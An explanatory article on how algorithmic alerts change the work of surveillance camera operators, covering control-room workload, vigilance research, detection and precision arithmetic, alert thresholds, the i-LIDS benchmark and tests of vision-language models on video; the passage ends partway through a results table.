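# Algorithmic alerts in camera control rooms: how they change what operators see and do

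## What happens in a camera control room

In a camera control room, paid staff called operators watch live pictures from surveillance cameras, tell police or guards what they have seen, and look after the recordings. Towns, airports, railways and shopping centres all run such rooms. Operators have traditionally sat in front of a video wall, a bank of screens showing live pictures from many cameras at once. Software has begun to change this by analysing the pictures from every camera and sending the operator an alert, a message that a camera may show an event on a preset list. Some systems no longer include a video wall.

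The control room in Aulnay-sous-Bois, a town of 86,000 people north-east of Paris, still has a wall of screens. When the news agency AFP described the room in June 2026, in a report carried by Boursorama, the wall was nearly 12 metres long and showed pictures from the town's 550 cameras. The mayor, Bruno Beschizza, would like 800 cameras. Twenty-three people staff the room in shifts, day and night. One used a joystick to zoom in on a badly parked car until its number plate filled the screen, then passed on the details so that the owner would be fined. Investigators send the room hundreds of formal requests for footage a year, and it keeps recordings for 30 days to answer them.

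Small rooms have the same basic parts. *Synthèse évaluation externe vidéoprotection Rennes 2017* (2017), a summary of an outside evaluation of the cameras in the Breton city of Rennes, describes a basement room with only artificial light. Four large screens, each split into nine tiles, hang on the wall. A single operator sits opposite at a wide desk with monitors and a joystick. The 36 tiles are enough to show all 29 of the city's cameras at once, which larger systems can rarely do.

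### The work besides watching

Operators spend much less of their day looking at the wall of screens than the layout of the room suggests. Le Goff (2013), in *Dans les « coulisses » du métier d'opérateur de vidéosurveillance*, drew on about 120 hours of observation in two municipal rooms near Paris, which he calls Alphaville (61 cameras, eight operators, open all night) and Bétaville (28 cameras, three operators, open from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m.). Operators there start their shift with a 20- to 30-minute sweep through the cameras to check that the equipment works and nothing looks out of order. After that, they do general watching in stretches of 10 or 15 minutes between other jobs. Le Goff puts the total at 90 minutes of an eight-hour shift at most, a rough upper limit, since he did not time it. He also cites a study of control rooms in Berlin shopping centres that arrived at 16% of working time.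 His total excludes a more active kind of watching, in which operators pick out a person or a group and follow them with the zoom, hoping to catch somebody in the act.

Radio, telephone and paperwork take up much of the rest. In Bétaville the operators answer the municipal police's telephone. Patrols radio in when they have fined a driver, taken up a post outside a school or had a wrecked car towed away, and the operator notes this down and later types it into an electronic log. Operators also search old footage, about once a day in Alphaville according to six months of its log. A search takes between 15 and 45 minutes, depending on how precisely the police or the victim can say where and when something happened, and the operator is not watching the live pictures during that time. Guidance from the Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2018), a British regulator, treats these searches as a normal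 part of the job. It says a monitoring centre should have formal procedures for reviewing footage and a private room where police can view it.

*Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026) describes a similar pattern at the airport in Quebec City, where operators face 60 cameras on a video wall and four more monitors on the desk. They monitor the cameras while taking calls from the field, writing security reports and coordinating the guards who manage arriving passengers. The researchers lent some of them a headset that tracked where they looked and flashed a reminder about any camera they had neglected for ten minutes. One operator who received a lot of reminders explained that there had been many other tasks to do on the computer.

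The French sociologist Laurent Mucchielli spent a week in the control room of a town of just under 20,000 people, with 16 cameras and four operators. *¿Cuál es el propósito de la videovigilancia?* (Mucchielli, 2021) reports that watching the school gates took 18% of working time during term, and watching the Wednesday market took about 5% over the year. Roughly 80% went on "general surveillance", which meant watching everything and nothing in particular. That figure covers the hours when general watching was the assigned duty, whereas Le Goff's 90 minutes is an estimate of how long operators actually looked. Mucchielli's account of those hours includes a lot of music, coffee, visits from policemen and glances at the clock.

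### Why most cameras go unwatched

Staffing alone makes it almost impossible for operators to watch every camera. If each of Aulnay's 23 staff works a 35-hour week, together they supply 805 hours. A week has 168 hours, so on average fewer than five people are in the room, each with well over 100 cameras, even before holidays and sick leave. This is a rough estimate, but Aulnay does not look like an outlier. *See no evil*, a review of research on surveillance work by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, cites control rooms where operators had up to 50 screens to monitor at once, and others where one person was responsible for as many as 175 cameras.

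Operators see only part of what the cameras film. When there are more cameras than the video wall can show at once, the wall shows them in rotation. A wall with room for 100 pictures would show each of 550 cameras less than a fifth of the time. A picture on the wall may also go unwatched. Le Goff found that operators preferred to move the four or five cameras they thought most interesting onto the monitor in front of them. They choose partly from experience, such as knowing that thieves have been active in a car park, and partly, as Hodgetts and colleagues note, from prejudice, with young men in hooded tops a frequent target. When an operator zooms in on a number plate, the camera stops filming the rest of the street. Operators' attention is limited too, but they would miss things for these other reasons even if it never lapsed.

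The recorder saves footage whether or not anyone is watching, which is why so much of the work is going back through it to find things.

### How rarely something happens

Most of what the cameras film is ordinary life. Marois and colleagues quote an estimate from a 2016 article by Mucchielli that an operator in a local police station might meet one critical incident every four days on average. The figure is second-hand and depends heavily on what counts as "critical". Mucchielli's later article reports that in 2011 the four operators in the mid-sized town he studied logged 811 events of every kind, or 0.7 per operator per working day. Only about 6% of the logged incidents involved crime, meaning fights, damage, traffic offences, theft and drug use. Around 80% concerned things like blocked pavements, dumped objects, bad parking and broken street lights. At those rates, an operator dealt with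 something most days and with a crime about once a month. The estimate of one critical incident every four days falls between those rates, which seems reasonable if "critical" also includes a lost child or a person who has collapsed in the street.

Live detections were rare even in a large city that Mucchielli also studied, which had about 870,000 people and 684 cameras at the end of 2015. Its operators made 1,253 live detections that year, which led to 248 arrests. That is between three and four detections a day for the whole room and fewer than two a year for each camera. In the same year, the room carried out 4,658 searches of recorded footage and issued 36,922 traffic fines by camera. Le Goff did not see operators catch any offender in the act during his 120 hours of observation.

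These counts are lower than the true number of events, because a log contains only what operators noticed or what somebody else reported to them. The logs can't show how many events were missed. The rate also varies. In the mid-sized town, the yearly total had once been around 2,500, and the operators attributed the fall to people learning where the cameras were. During a riot, more incidents can happen in an hour than a control room can follow.

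### Three ways to set up the room

Pikaar (2015), in *Human Factors Guidelines for the design of CCTV-systems*, distinguishes camera tasks by whether a trigger starts them. In tasks without a trigger, the operator scans the pictures until something unusual turns up, then works out what it is and whether to act. In the others, the operator turns to the cameras only when prompted, for example by a phone call from an employee who has seen an incident, a ship radioing a lock-keeper, or an alarm on a piece of machinery.

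With a video wall alone, operators both scan, when they have time, and respond to triggers, which come mostly from people, such as a patrol on the radio or a caller on the telephone. They also have a general view, meaning live pictures they can watch whether or not software has flagged something. Aulnay works this way today.

Between 2021 and 2023 Aulnay also used software that directed operators to a particular camera when it detected behaviour or situations matching preset criteria. The first use the mayor mentions is identifying people who dump rubbish, which he says costs the town more than €600,000 a year to clear. He had to stop in 2023, when a law passed for the Paris Olympics allowed such software at sites linked to the Games and the authorities did not select Aulnay for the trial. Those two years provide little evidence of whether alerts help. Beschizza concedes that nobody carried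 out a scientific study, and an opposition councillor, Oussouf Siby, has spent three years asking for an independent evaluation. Aulnay is still a useful example of how alerts fit into a control room. The software gives operators extra prompts to check a camera, and those who doubt it or have a quiet quarter of an hour can still look around.

An alert-driven interface removes most or all of the general view. The operator's screen shows alerts, each with a few seconds of video from the moment that set it off. The operator watches the clip, decides whether the event is real and either passes it on or dismisses it. The interface removes what Pikaar calls the untriggered task. If a camera produces no alerts, the operator may not see its pictures for an entire shift, even though the software is analysing them the whole time.

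The same software can feed either of the last two arrangements, which differ in whether the operator can see anything besides what the software sends. William Roizes, who runs Aulnay's municipal police, told AFP that in ten years there may no longer be people behind the cameras, but Siby, the councillor, strongly disagrees.

### Counting hits, misses and false alerts

Comparing these arrangements requires a few terms from the study of detection. A hit is a relevant event that produced an alert. A false alert is an alert raised when no relevant event took place. A miss is a relevant event that the software, the operator or both failed to detect. In the table below, the misses are the software's. The table uses invented numbers for 100 cameras running for a day. Their footage divides into 144,000 one-minute pieces, 20 of which contain an event the software was set to find.

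| | Event took place | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 (hits) | 144 (false alerts) | 160 |
| No alert | 4 (misses) | 143,836 | 143,840 |
| Total | 20 | 143,980 | 144,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that produce an alert, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a real event, here 16 out of 160, or 10%. The two are easy to confuse, and a supplier who advertises "80% detection" has given only the sensitivity. The base rate is how common the event is, here 20 minutes in 144,000, or one minute in 7,200.

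The low precision may look like the mark of bad software. Yet this software raised a false alert in only one quiet minute out of every thousand. There are simply so many quiet minutes that a tiny error rate yields 144 false alerts, which swamp the 16 hits. Write *s* for sensitivity, *b* for the base rate and *f* for the share of quiet minutes that set off an alert, and the relation is

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

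If the number of events halves to 10 and the software stays the same, it finds 8 of them and still raises about 144 false alerts, so precision drops from 10% to about 5%. A precision figure from a busy Saturday night therefore does not apply to a quiet Tuesday, and any precision figure should be reported with the base rate.

The top row of the table means that an operator gets an alert about every nine minutes, and nine in ten are false. What operators see of the events in the bottom row depends on the layout of the room. If there is a video wall, somebody might notice one of the four missed events, though this is far from certain given the number of cameras and staff. If operators see only alerts and clips, none of the four reaches a screen unless a patrol or a member of the public calls in. The same is true of events the software was never set to detect. If it looks only for dumped rubbish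 and a man collapses beside the bins, his collapse would be counted among the 143,836 minutes in which nothing happened, rather than as a miss.

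## How well people watch many live pictures

How much operators lose when the video wall is removed depends on how much of it they would have noticed. Companies that sell alerts tend to say they would have noticed very little. In *The Human Ceiling*, a white paper for the alert company Ambient.ai, Russell argues that detection falls within minutes of starting to watch and falls again with every extra picture, so live monitoring can't grow with the number of cameras unless software does the detecting. The evidence that detection falls as pictures are added is fairly good, but the evidence that it falls within minutes is much weaker than the sales literature suggests.

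### How many pictures a person can watch

In the best-known experiment, Tickner and Poulton (1973) had people watch 4, 9 or 16 pictures from prison cameras at once and try to detect suspicious events. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) gives the results, which are in the second column below. The third column is calculated on the assumption that every picture shows ten events.

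| Pictures watched at once | Share of events detected | Events detected, at ten per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 33 of 40 |
| 9 | 84% | 76 of 90 |
| 16 | 64% | 102 of 160 |

The detection rate did not fall when people went from watching four pictures to nine, but it fell by 20 percentage points when they went from nine to 16. Russell presents these figures under a heading that says detections "collapse". Yet on these numbers a person with 16 pictures still detects more events than a person with nine, because there are more to detect. If a room with 16 cameras showed its operator only nine, the operator would detect 76 of the 160 events instead of 102. The experiment therefore supports adding operators or software help, but gives little reason to show each operator fewer pictures.

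Wallace and colleagues found in 1997 that people also detected fewer targets as the number of town-centre scenes on the display increased. Operators seem to be aware of this. When Wallace and Diffley interviewed operators for a 1998 report, 82% were confident of monitoring only up to 16 screens, and half felt comfortable with up to four.

A maximum of 16 pictures per operator has since become a rule of thumb. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012), a literature survey for a group of Dutch companies and public bodies, found that most sources give this limit, though the evidence is thin and the right number depends on the task. Russell traces the rule to Tickner and Poulton. If that is right, it's an odd reading of their results, because detection had already dropped at 16 pictures and they tested nothing between nine and 16.

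It may also be better to limit the total amount of visual information than the number of pictures. Hodgetts and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Stainer's group in which people detected less when there was more visual information, whether it was in one scene or spread over several. A single crowded square could therefore be harder to watch than several empty corridors. People also detected important targets better than unimportant ones, and the gap widened as scenes were added. This suggests that people with too much to watch neglect the less important things first.

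### What working operators look at

The researchers in these experiments assumed that operators watch the wall of monitors. Stainer and colleagues tested this assumption by studying two operators in the Tayside Police control room in Dundee, which received pictures from around 100 cameras and showed them on 47 monitors. Some monitors showed four quiet scenes at once, such as car parks, and others cycled through up to five cameras. Each operator also had a spot monitor, a screen on which they could call up any camera. The operators wore eye-tracking glasses for 15 minutes during each of the morning, afternoon and night shifts.

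Both operators spent more than 90% of their viewing time on the spot monitor in every session. One, who had about ten years in the job, never looked at the wall in the morning or at night. The other, who had two years, spent between 1.5% and about 8% of the time on it. Looks at the wall lasted between one and four seconds, and the researchers think operators used them mainly to find something worth calling up.

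Success in this way of working depends on picking the right camera. One operator changed camera every 27 seconds on average and the other every 62 seconds. At those speeds, viewing 100 cameras in turn would take between 45 minutes and an hour and three quarters. Both operators instead went where they expected trouble. Some cameras facing nightclubs took up a large part of the night shift, though neither operator viewed them in the morning or afternoon. Stainer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which untrained people watching a single scene were as good as trained operators at predicting violence. If so, much of an operator's skill must be in knowing which scene to watch.

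Two operators and 90 minutes of recording are weak evidence, particularly as one operator had trained the other. Still, the result agrees with what Le Goff saw near Paris, where operators brought four or five favourite cameras onto the monitor in front of them. It also means that the 64% in the prison experiment doesn't apply to a working control room, where detection is probably high on the camera an operator has called up and very low on the rest. Operators who move to an alert-driven interface may regret losing the freedom to call up a camera on a hunch more than they regret losing the video wall.

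More cameras make it harder to choose which pictures to watch. Russell cites a field study of a city that went from 14 cameras to 146, where proactive surveillance, meaning watching for trouble that nobody has reported yet, fell by up to 47%. This is among the most useful evidence for the white paper's argument, and it is unrelated to fading attention.

### Missing what is in plain view

Operators can pick the right camera and still miss the event. One reason is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something clearly visible because attention is on something else. In Simons and Chabris's classic demonstration, viewers counted the passes in a film of a basketball game, and 56% failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it.

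Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, tested this with surveillance footage. They recruited 84 infantry soldiers who regularly monitored cameras and 87 civilians who never had, and asked them to describe aloud anything that might threaten security, as if to a colleague on the ground. The film shows an alley in daylight. A woman arrives with a bicycle, there is some pushing, she appears to take part in a drug deal, and somebody steals the bicycle. About 30 seconds in, a different woman walks in at the back of the scene, looks straight into the camera and leaves. Half the participants saw a version in which she puts a suspicious parcel on the ground, and the other half saw one in which she is dressed as a pirate, with a parrot on her shoulder. She is visible for nine seconds, and all 20 people in a separate group who were asked to look out for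 her saw her.

Afterwards, 66% of the participants could not report the woman. Among those who could have seen the pirate, 79% missed her, and among those who could have seen the woman with the parcel, 55% did. Experience did not help. The woman with the parcel was missed by 61% of the soldiers and 50% of the civilians, a difference that could be due to chance.

The strict scoring counted people as having missed the woman if they had noticed somebody but couldn't say what she was, including one who remembered a man with a saxophone. When Näsholm and colleagues accepted any mention of a figure in the background, the share who missed her fell to 39% overall and to 24% for the parcel. The looser count is arguably fairer to operators, who can zoom in on a figure they have half noticed or play the footage back. But a colleague in the alley would have heard only what people said aloud while the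 film was running, and even by the looser count 57% never mentioned her then.

Participants missed the parcel while watching a real incident on one good-quality screen and doing what the researchers had asked. Some saw a film of about two minutes and others saw one of 43 minutes that ended with the same events. The length made no significant difference, which suggests that tiredness wasn't the cause. But the longer film was a weak test of tiredness because it mostly showed an empty alley, with 17 passers-by, so people may have relaxed and then paid attention again once the pushing began. The soldiers were also only a rough stand-in for full-time operators, since the researchers put their experience at about 250 hours on average.

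### How detection changes over time

A vigilance decrement is a drop in detection as a person keeps watch for longer. The idea goes back to Norman Mackworth, whom the British air force commissioned in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe his experiment in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. People spent two hours watching a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reporting its occasional double jumps. Detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

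Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, asked 42 full-time operators to detect four types of behaviour in a 90-minute surveillance video concerning asset protection in heavy industry. As a group, the operators showed no vigilance decrement. The researchers then tested 31 novices and divided the operators into generalists and specialists, according to the kind of surveillance they did at work.

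Overall, the 73 participants detected half of the target behaviours. They also raised many false alarms, reporting target behaviours that had not taken place. Novices and generalists got worse over the 90 minutes, while specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. The 42 operators as a group showed no decline, apparently because the generalists' decline and the specialists' improvement cancelled out.

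The 50% result is the more worrying one, because these people knew what to look for and knew they were being tested. The specialists' results are harder to interpret. Their jobs may have taught them to keep watching, or employers may have picked people who were already good at it, and we can't tell which from this study's design. Dividing 42 people also leaves small groups, so I would want the study repeated before relying on the late improvement.

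*Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* (Donald and Donald, 2014) examined how the same 73 people behaved while watching. Most disengaged at times and then returned to the task. Almost a quarter disengaged within the first 30 minutes, while a third showed no outward sign of disengagement in the whole 90. People who disengaged detected less. An average curve of declining attention does not show these differences between people.

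Russell, apparently describing the same experiment, says that operators detected about half of the behaviours and that their vigilance fell with time. That is true of the novices and generalists, but Russell leaves out the specialists and the fact that the 42 operators as a group did not decline.

### The 20-minute claim

Security companies and guidance often say that attention collapses after about 20 minutes of watching screens. The IAHSS Foundation's *Physical and Psychological Limitations*, guidance for hospital security staff, repeats the figure and credits it to "Rhodes". Russell found nearly the same words in 2002 testimony by the US Government Accountability Office on the security of federal buildings.

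Russell traces the wording to a 1999 guide to school security by Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Green writes that Sandia ran experiments for the Department of Energy 20 years earlier in which people watched monitors for particular events for several hours a day. She reports that after 20 minutes, most people's attention had fallen "well below acceptable levels". She does not name a report of the experiments or say how many people took part, how many events they missed or what level would have been acceptable.

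The source does contain the claim but offers no data to check it against. Green wanted to persuade schools to record video and review it afterwards instead of paying staff to watch it live all day. She made an exception for times when staff expect an incident, such as a lunch hour when thieves often break into parked cars, which would mean watching for three times the supposed limit.

In a more precise version that also circulates, operators miss 45% of activity after 12 minutes and 95% after 22. Russell rejects this version because it has no traceable source, even though the figures would help a company sell alerts. The white paper still includes a graph of falling performance, with a marker at 20 minutes. According to its caption, the curve is illustrative and does not come from any single dataset.

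In the thesis *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, Donald notes that most vigilance research puts the decline at between 20 and 35 minutes. Twenty minutes is therefore a plausible figure for a measurable decline, but that is much less severe than a collapse. For camera operators, Donald found only anecdotal evidence that attention drifts after 15 minutes, and nobody had linked the drift to missed events.

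Operators also seldom watch for that long without a break. Le Goff saw them watch for 10 or 15 minutes at a time between other jobs, and most of the declines seen in laboratories would not have begun by then. In rooms like those, operators probably miss more events because nobody has called up the camera than because their attention has faded.

### Whether the decline appears at work

Researchers disagree about how far the laboratory results apply to real jobs. One team working for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, pointed out that laboratory tasks typically use brief, barely perceptible signals. Another noted that people who monitor for a living also have to interpret what they see and decide what to do. Participants in an experiment also know that nothing terrible will happen if they miss something.

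In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, only four of which had looked for it in real work. They added a fifth, but none of the five concerns surveillance cameras.

| Task | People watching | Change with time |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime radar, 1944 | Not reported | Detection fell after 30 minutes for submarines and 45 for aircraft |
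| Air traffic radar with simulated events mixed in | 16 operators | No decline |
| Airport baggage X-rays with simulated threats | 22 screeners | No difference between 20-minute sessions and sessions of up to 60; some decline under a high workload |
| Mammograms in Norway | 148 radiologists | About 5% fewer cancers found over the first 100 cases, and 19% fewer false alarms |
| Mammograms in England (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues) | 360 specialists | No fall in detection over 200 cases, and fewer false alarms |

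The English study is by far the strongest. It covered more than a million women, and in part of the data two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders, so the researchers could check that harder cases had not come first. Detection stayed level throughout the work, which lasted more than two hours for most readers. Meanwhile, the share of women readers called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

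Fewer callbacks with the same number of cancers found suggests that readers had changed how readily they raised an alarm. The same distinction runs through the wider dispute about vigilance. People may detect less because they have become worse at telling events from non-events, or because they have become more reluctant to report what they see. Researchers separate the two with a pair of measures. If *H* is the share of events a person reports and *F* is the share of non-events that the person wrongly reports, then

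*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more caution. Take an invented operator who begins a shift by reporting 80% of events and 10% of non-events, and ends it at 60% and 3%. Detection has dropped by 20 points, yet *d′* is about 2.1 both times, while *c* has risen from 0.2 to 0.8. The operator can still tell the difference but now wants more evidence before speaking up. Had the false alarms stayed at 10%, *d′* would have fallen to about 1.5, a real loss of discrimination.

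Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies link the decline most consistently to growing caution and brief lapses of attention. Evidence that people become less able to tell targets from non-targets is more mixed. If caution is a large part of the decline, some of it may be a reasonable response to hours in which nearly every suspicion comes to nothing. In that case, telling operators how their reports turned out might help more than a rest break.

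Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against applying their result to other kinds of work, and camera surveillance differs in an important way. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, and the reader can rest between cases, whereas events on a street continue whether or not the operator is watching. In that respect surveillance is closer to wartime radar, the one task in the table where detection clearly fell with time. The size of any decline in control rooms will remain unknown until somebody measures detection there across real shifts.

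The rarity of targets may matter more than the time spent watching. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Even one in a hundred is frequent for a control room. Operators in the mid-sized town Mucchielli studied dealt with a crime about once a month.

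## How the software selects what operators see

Software can analyse the footage from every camera for a whole shift, which no team of operators can do. It filters out nearly all of this footage, and in an alert-driven interface operators see only the rest. An event reaches them only if it passes several steps, each with settings that an engineer or a customer has chosen.

### From a frame to a tracked object

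Video is a series of still images, or frames, and software stores each frame as a grid of numbers that record the colour of every point. *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision* (Idrees, Shah and Surette, 2018) explains how a program learns to identify what a frame shows. For example, people label some pictures "weapon" and others "not weapon", and the program finds the numerical patterns that distinguish the two groups. It can then estimate how likely a new picture is to contain a weapon.

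Current detectors also draw a box around each object they find and give it a score. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) describe a system that runs detectors for faces, number plates, weapons, fire and violent behaviour on the same pictures. They trained the weapon detector partly on pictures of phones, wallets and bank cards, so that it would not mistake these for weapons. In a test on 2,191 new images, it found 90% of the weapons, and 94% of its detections were correct. But about four in five of those images contained a weapon, so on an ordinary street, where weapons are rare, a far smaller share of its detections would be correct.

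A detector treats each frame separately, so the software also needs a tracker to match a person in one frame to the same person in the next. Dumitru and Spînu's system does this by checking how far detection boxes in successive frames overlap. Idrees and colleagues note that tracking is harder when objects look alike or pass in front of one another. On a busy railway platform, a tracker could easily mistake one commuter in a dark coat for another.

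### Applying a rule

The software can now apply a rule to the objects it has tracked. Neyland and Möllers, in *Algorithmic IF…THEN rules and the conditions and consequences of power*, studied two projects that developed alert software for transport hubs. They reproduce the rules one team wrote for finding abandoned luggage at an airport and in railway stations. The software raises an alert when all of these conditions hold:

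- A new object appears, the software classifies it as luggage, and it has separated from a person.
- The object is inside the monitored area.
- The person is further away from it than a set distance, such as 2 or 10 metres.
- The person stays away for longer than a set time, such as 30 seconds or a minute.

The software cannot classify a bag hidden by a bench, or measure the owner's distance from it if the tracker loses the owner in a crowd. The settings matter even when detection and tracking work perfectly. If the rule requires the owner to be more than 10 metres away for one minute, a man who stands 8 metres from his bag never triggers it, and a thief can take an unattended bag after 40 seconds without causing an alert. Limits of 2 metres and 30 seconds would cover both cases, but the rule would also flag every traveller who leaves a bag for more than half a minute to read the departure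 board.

Rules have the advantage of being readable, so an operator who gets an alert about a bag can find out exactly what triggered it. The software company CVEDIA offers similar rules for people who enter a restricted area, stay somewhere too long or form too large a crowd. Most of these rules describe simple patterns of position, number and time.

### Scores, confirmation and clips

Detectors produce many doubtful detections, so the software keeps only those whose score reaches a threshold. Dumitru and Spînu set the threshold at 0.40 for fire, 0.7 for weapons and 0.55 for smoke, because grey surfaces, clouds and steam can look like smoke. A higher score means a more convincing detection, but a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance that there is a weapon.

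In Dumitru and Spînu's system, a fire or smoke detection must persist over several frames to trigger an alert, however high its score in a single frame. The software also rejects boxes of an implausible size or colour. After an alert, a cooldown period prevents repeated alerts about the same fire. Dumitru and Spînu tested these steps on 49 videos, 24 of which showed fire or smoke. Without the extra steps, the software raised a false alert on 13 of the 25 harmless videos. With them, it raised one false alert and missed one of the 24 real events.

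That is a large gain with a small drawback, although with only 25 harmless videos, the true false-alert rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. The gain also depends on having several frames to compare. On a separate set of still images, the filters for score, size and colour cut detection from 90% to 54%. An event that is brief or hidden by a passing lorry may not stay in view long enough for the software to confirm it.

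Finally, the software prepares what the operator will see. According to an operator guide to the iSentry software from Milestone Systems, an operator who selects an alert gets a still picture, a short animation made from at least three stills, or live video with playback, depending on the settings. Operators can also choose a view called "Show only Alerts", which hides the list of cameras.

Where a clip starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If the luggage rule triggers an alert only after a bag has been left for a minute, a 15-second clip that ends at the alert shows just a bag sitting on a platform. The operator can't see who left it, or whether that person put it down carefully or ran. To show this, the software has to keep recent footage in memory and start the clip when the bag and its owner separated.

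### Two thresholds for 200 cameras

The threshold greatly affects how much operators see. A hypothetical control room with 200 cameras produces 1,600 camera-hours of footage in an eight-hour shift, including four events that the software should find. The table compares the average results of two settings of the same software over many such shifts.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
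| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False alerts per camera-hour | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Real events found | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Real events missed | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| False alerts | 160 | 16 |
| Total alerts | about 164 | about 19 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 15% |
| Total length of 15-second clips | 41 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of all footage in clips | 0.04% | 0.005% |

With the looser threshold, operators get an alert about every three minutes, and 98% of the alerts are false. With the stricter threshold, they get one every 25 minutes, but the software misses three times as many events. Moving from the stricter setting to the looser one adds 180 false alerts for each extra event found. That may be worthwhile if the event is a person with a gun, but not if it is a dumped mattress.

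A video wall with room for 16 pictures would display 8% of the footage, nearly 190 times as much as the clips under the looser threshold. The clips are still much better for events on the software's list. If the wall showed cameras at random and the events were short, it would display about one event every three shifts, and an operator might not be looking. Operators do better than random selection when they know where to expect trouble, but they would have to do much better to match the clips' 3.6 events out of four. The wall is better for anything not on the list, because it still displays 8% of it, while the clips include it only by luck.

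The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. *Event Detection in Videos* (2026) gives the example of face-matching software on a single camera. If the software scans an airport crowd for wanted people, a miss lets a wanted person through, while a false match takes an operator only a few seconds to check. The airport therefore needs a looser threshold than a secure door unlocked by the same software, where a false match lets in an intruder and a miss only makes an employee try again. The case for a looser threshold at the airport is strongest when alerts are rare, because a few seconds of checking adds up over 160 false alerts in a shift.

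### How i-LIDS weighted false alerts against misses

The British government once ran a benchmark for surveillance software, using a collection of test footage launched in 2006 as the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems, or i-LIDS. The Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) describes tests for detecting unattended bags on an underground platform, vehicles parked in a defined zone for more than 60 seconds, people using monitored doorways and intruders between two security fences. Developers could practise on two sets of recordings for each test, while the government kept a third set private for its own evaluations. Software that did well enough went into a catalogue for government buyers and operators of critical infrastructure.

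Developers could enter software for either of two roles. In the "Operational Alert" role, a person had to deal with each detection as it happened. In the "Event Recording" role, the software only triggered a recording for somebody to analyse later. False alerts counted for less in the recording role because they interrupted no one.

The benchmark did this with a weight called the recall bias, written α. Recall is another name for sensitivity. In evaluation code from LIRIS, a French computer science laboratory, the combined score takes this form, with *P* for precision and *R* for recall:

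*F* = (1 + α)*PR* / (α*P* + *R*).

When α is 1, precision and recall count equally. As α rises, the score depends more on finding events and less on avoiding false alerts, so α was set higher for the recording role. With α at 1, the looser threshold in the table above scores 0.04 and the stricter one 0.25. The looser threshold would score higher only if α were above about 120.

The result depends heavily on how many events the test footage contains, and the Home Office had people act out extra events for some of the recordings. Suppose 24 hours of footage contained 100 events. At the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alerts per hour, the looser setting would find 90 events and raise between two and three false alerts. With α at 1, it would score 0.94 and the stricter setting would score 0.82, reversing their order even though the software is the same. Developers who tune software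 to score well on footage full of incidents may therefore choose a threshold that would flood a quiet control room with false alerts.

i-LIDS is now history. The government's page *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* records that distribution of the footage ended on 30 November 2014, though a private organisation, BRE, continued to offer evaluations. The test for following a person across several cameras had attracted too few entries to continue. Current research does not fill the gap. Dumitru and Spînu count false alerts per video, for example, and a control room cannot convert that into false alerts per camera-hour without knowing much more about the videos. *Event Detection in Videos* also warns that researchers still have no reliable way to predict from benchmark scores how software will perform on unfamiliar footage.

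### Looking for anything unusual

Rules can only find events that somebody thought of. Anomaly scoring is meant to avoid this by measuring how much the footage differs from what a camera normally shows. In the version that Idrees and colleagues were developing in 2018, the software divides video into short segments, compares the appearance and movement in each with a store of familiar examples, and flags segments that don't match. If someone judges a flagged segment to be normal, the software adds it to the store. Each camera has its own store because what is normal in a car park may be strange in a station.

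Software that flags departures from the usual pattern could in principle produce an alert about a man who collapses beside the bins, even in a system set up to catch fly-tippers. But as Idrees and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a precise definition of "normal", and it changes with the time of day, the weather and the size of the crowd. Unusual events are also often harmless. A brass band would depart further from the usual pattern than a pickpocket working in a crowd. And if people sell drugs on the same corner every evening, the software may come to treat that as normal.

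### Giving software written instructions

A third approach uses vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. A customer can describe an event in ordinary words instead of writing a rule about distances and times. In *AI Operator*, the security company Hakimo advertises software that detects threats from such descriptions with "no hard rules required".

Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, tested four fairly small models of this kind on 950 videos of crimes, accidents and explosions. They took one frame per second and asked the models a yes-or-no question about it, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" They then checked 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos by hand and marked the frames in which the event was recognisable. They also asked the models about all 13 types of event in 50 ordinary videos. The table shows how often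 each model answered yes.

| Model | Frames showing the event | Other frames from the same videos | Frames from ordinary videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% |

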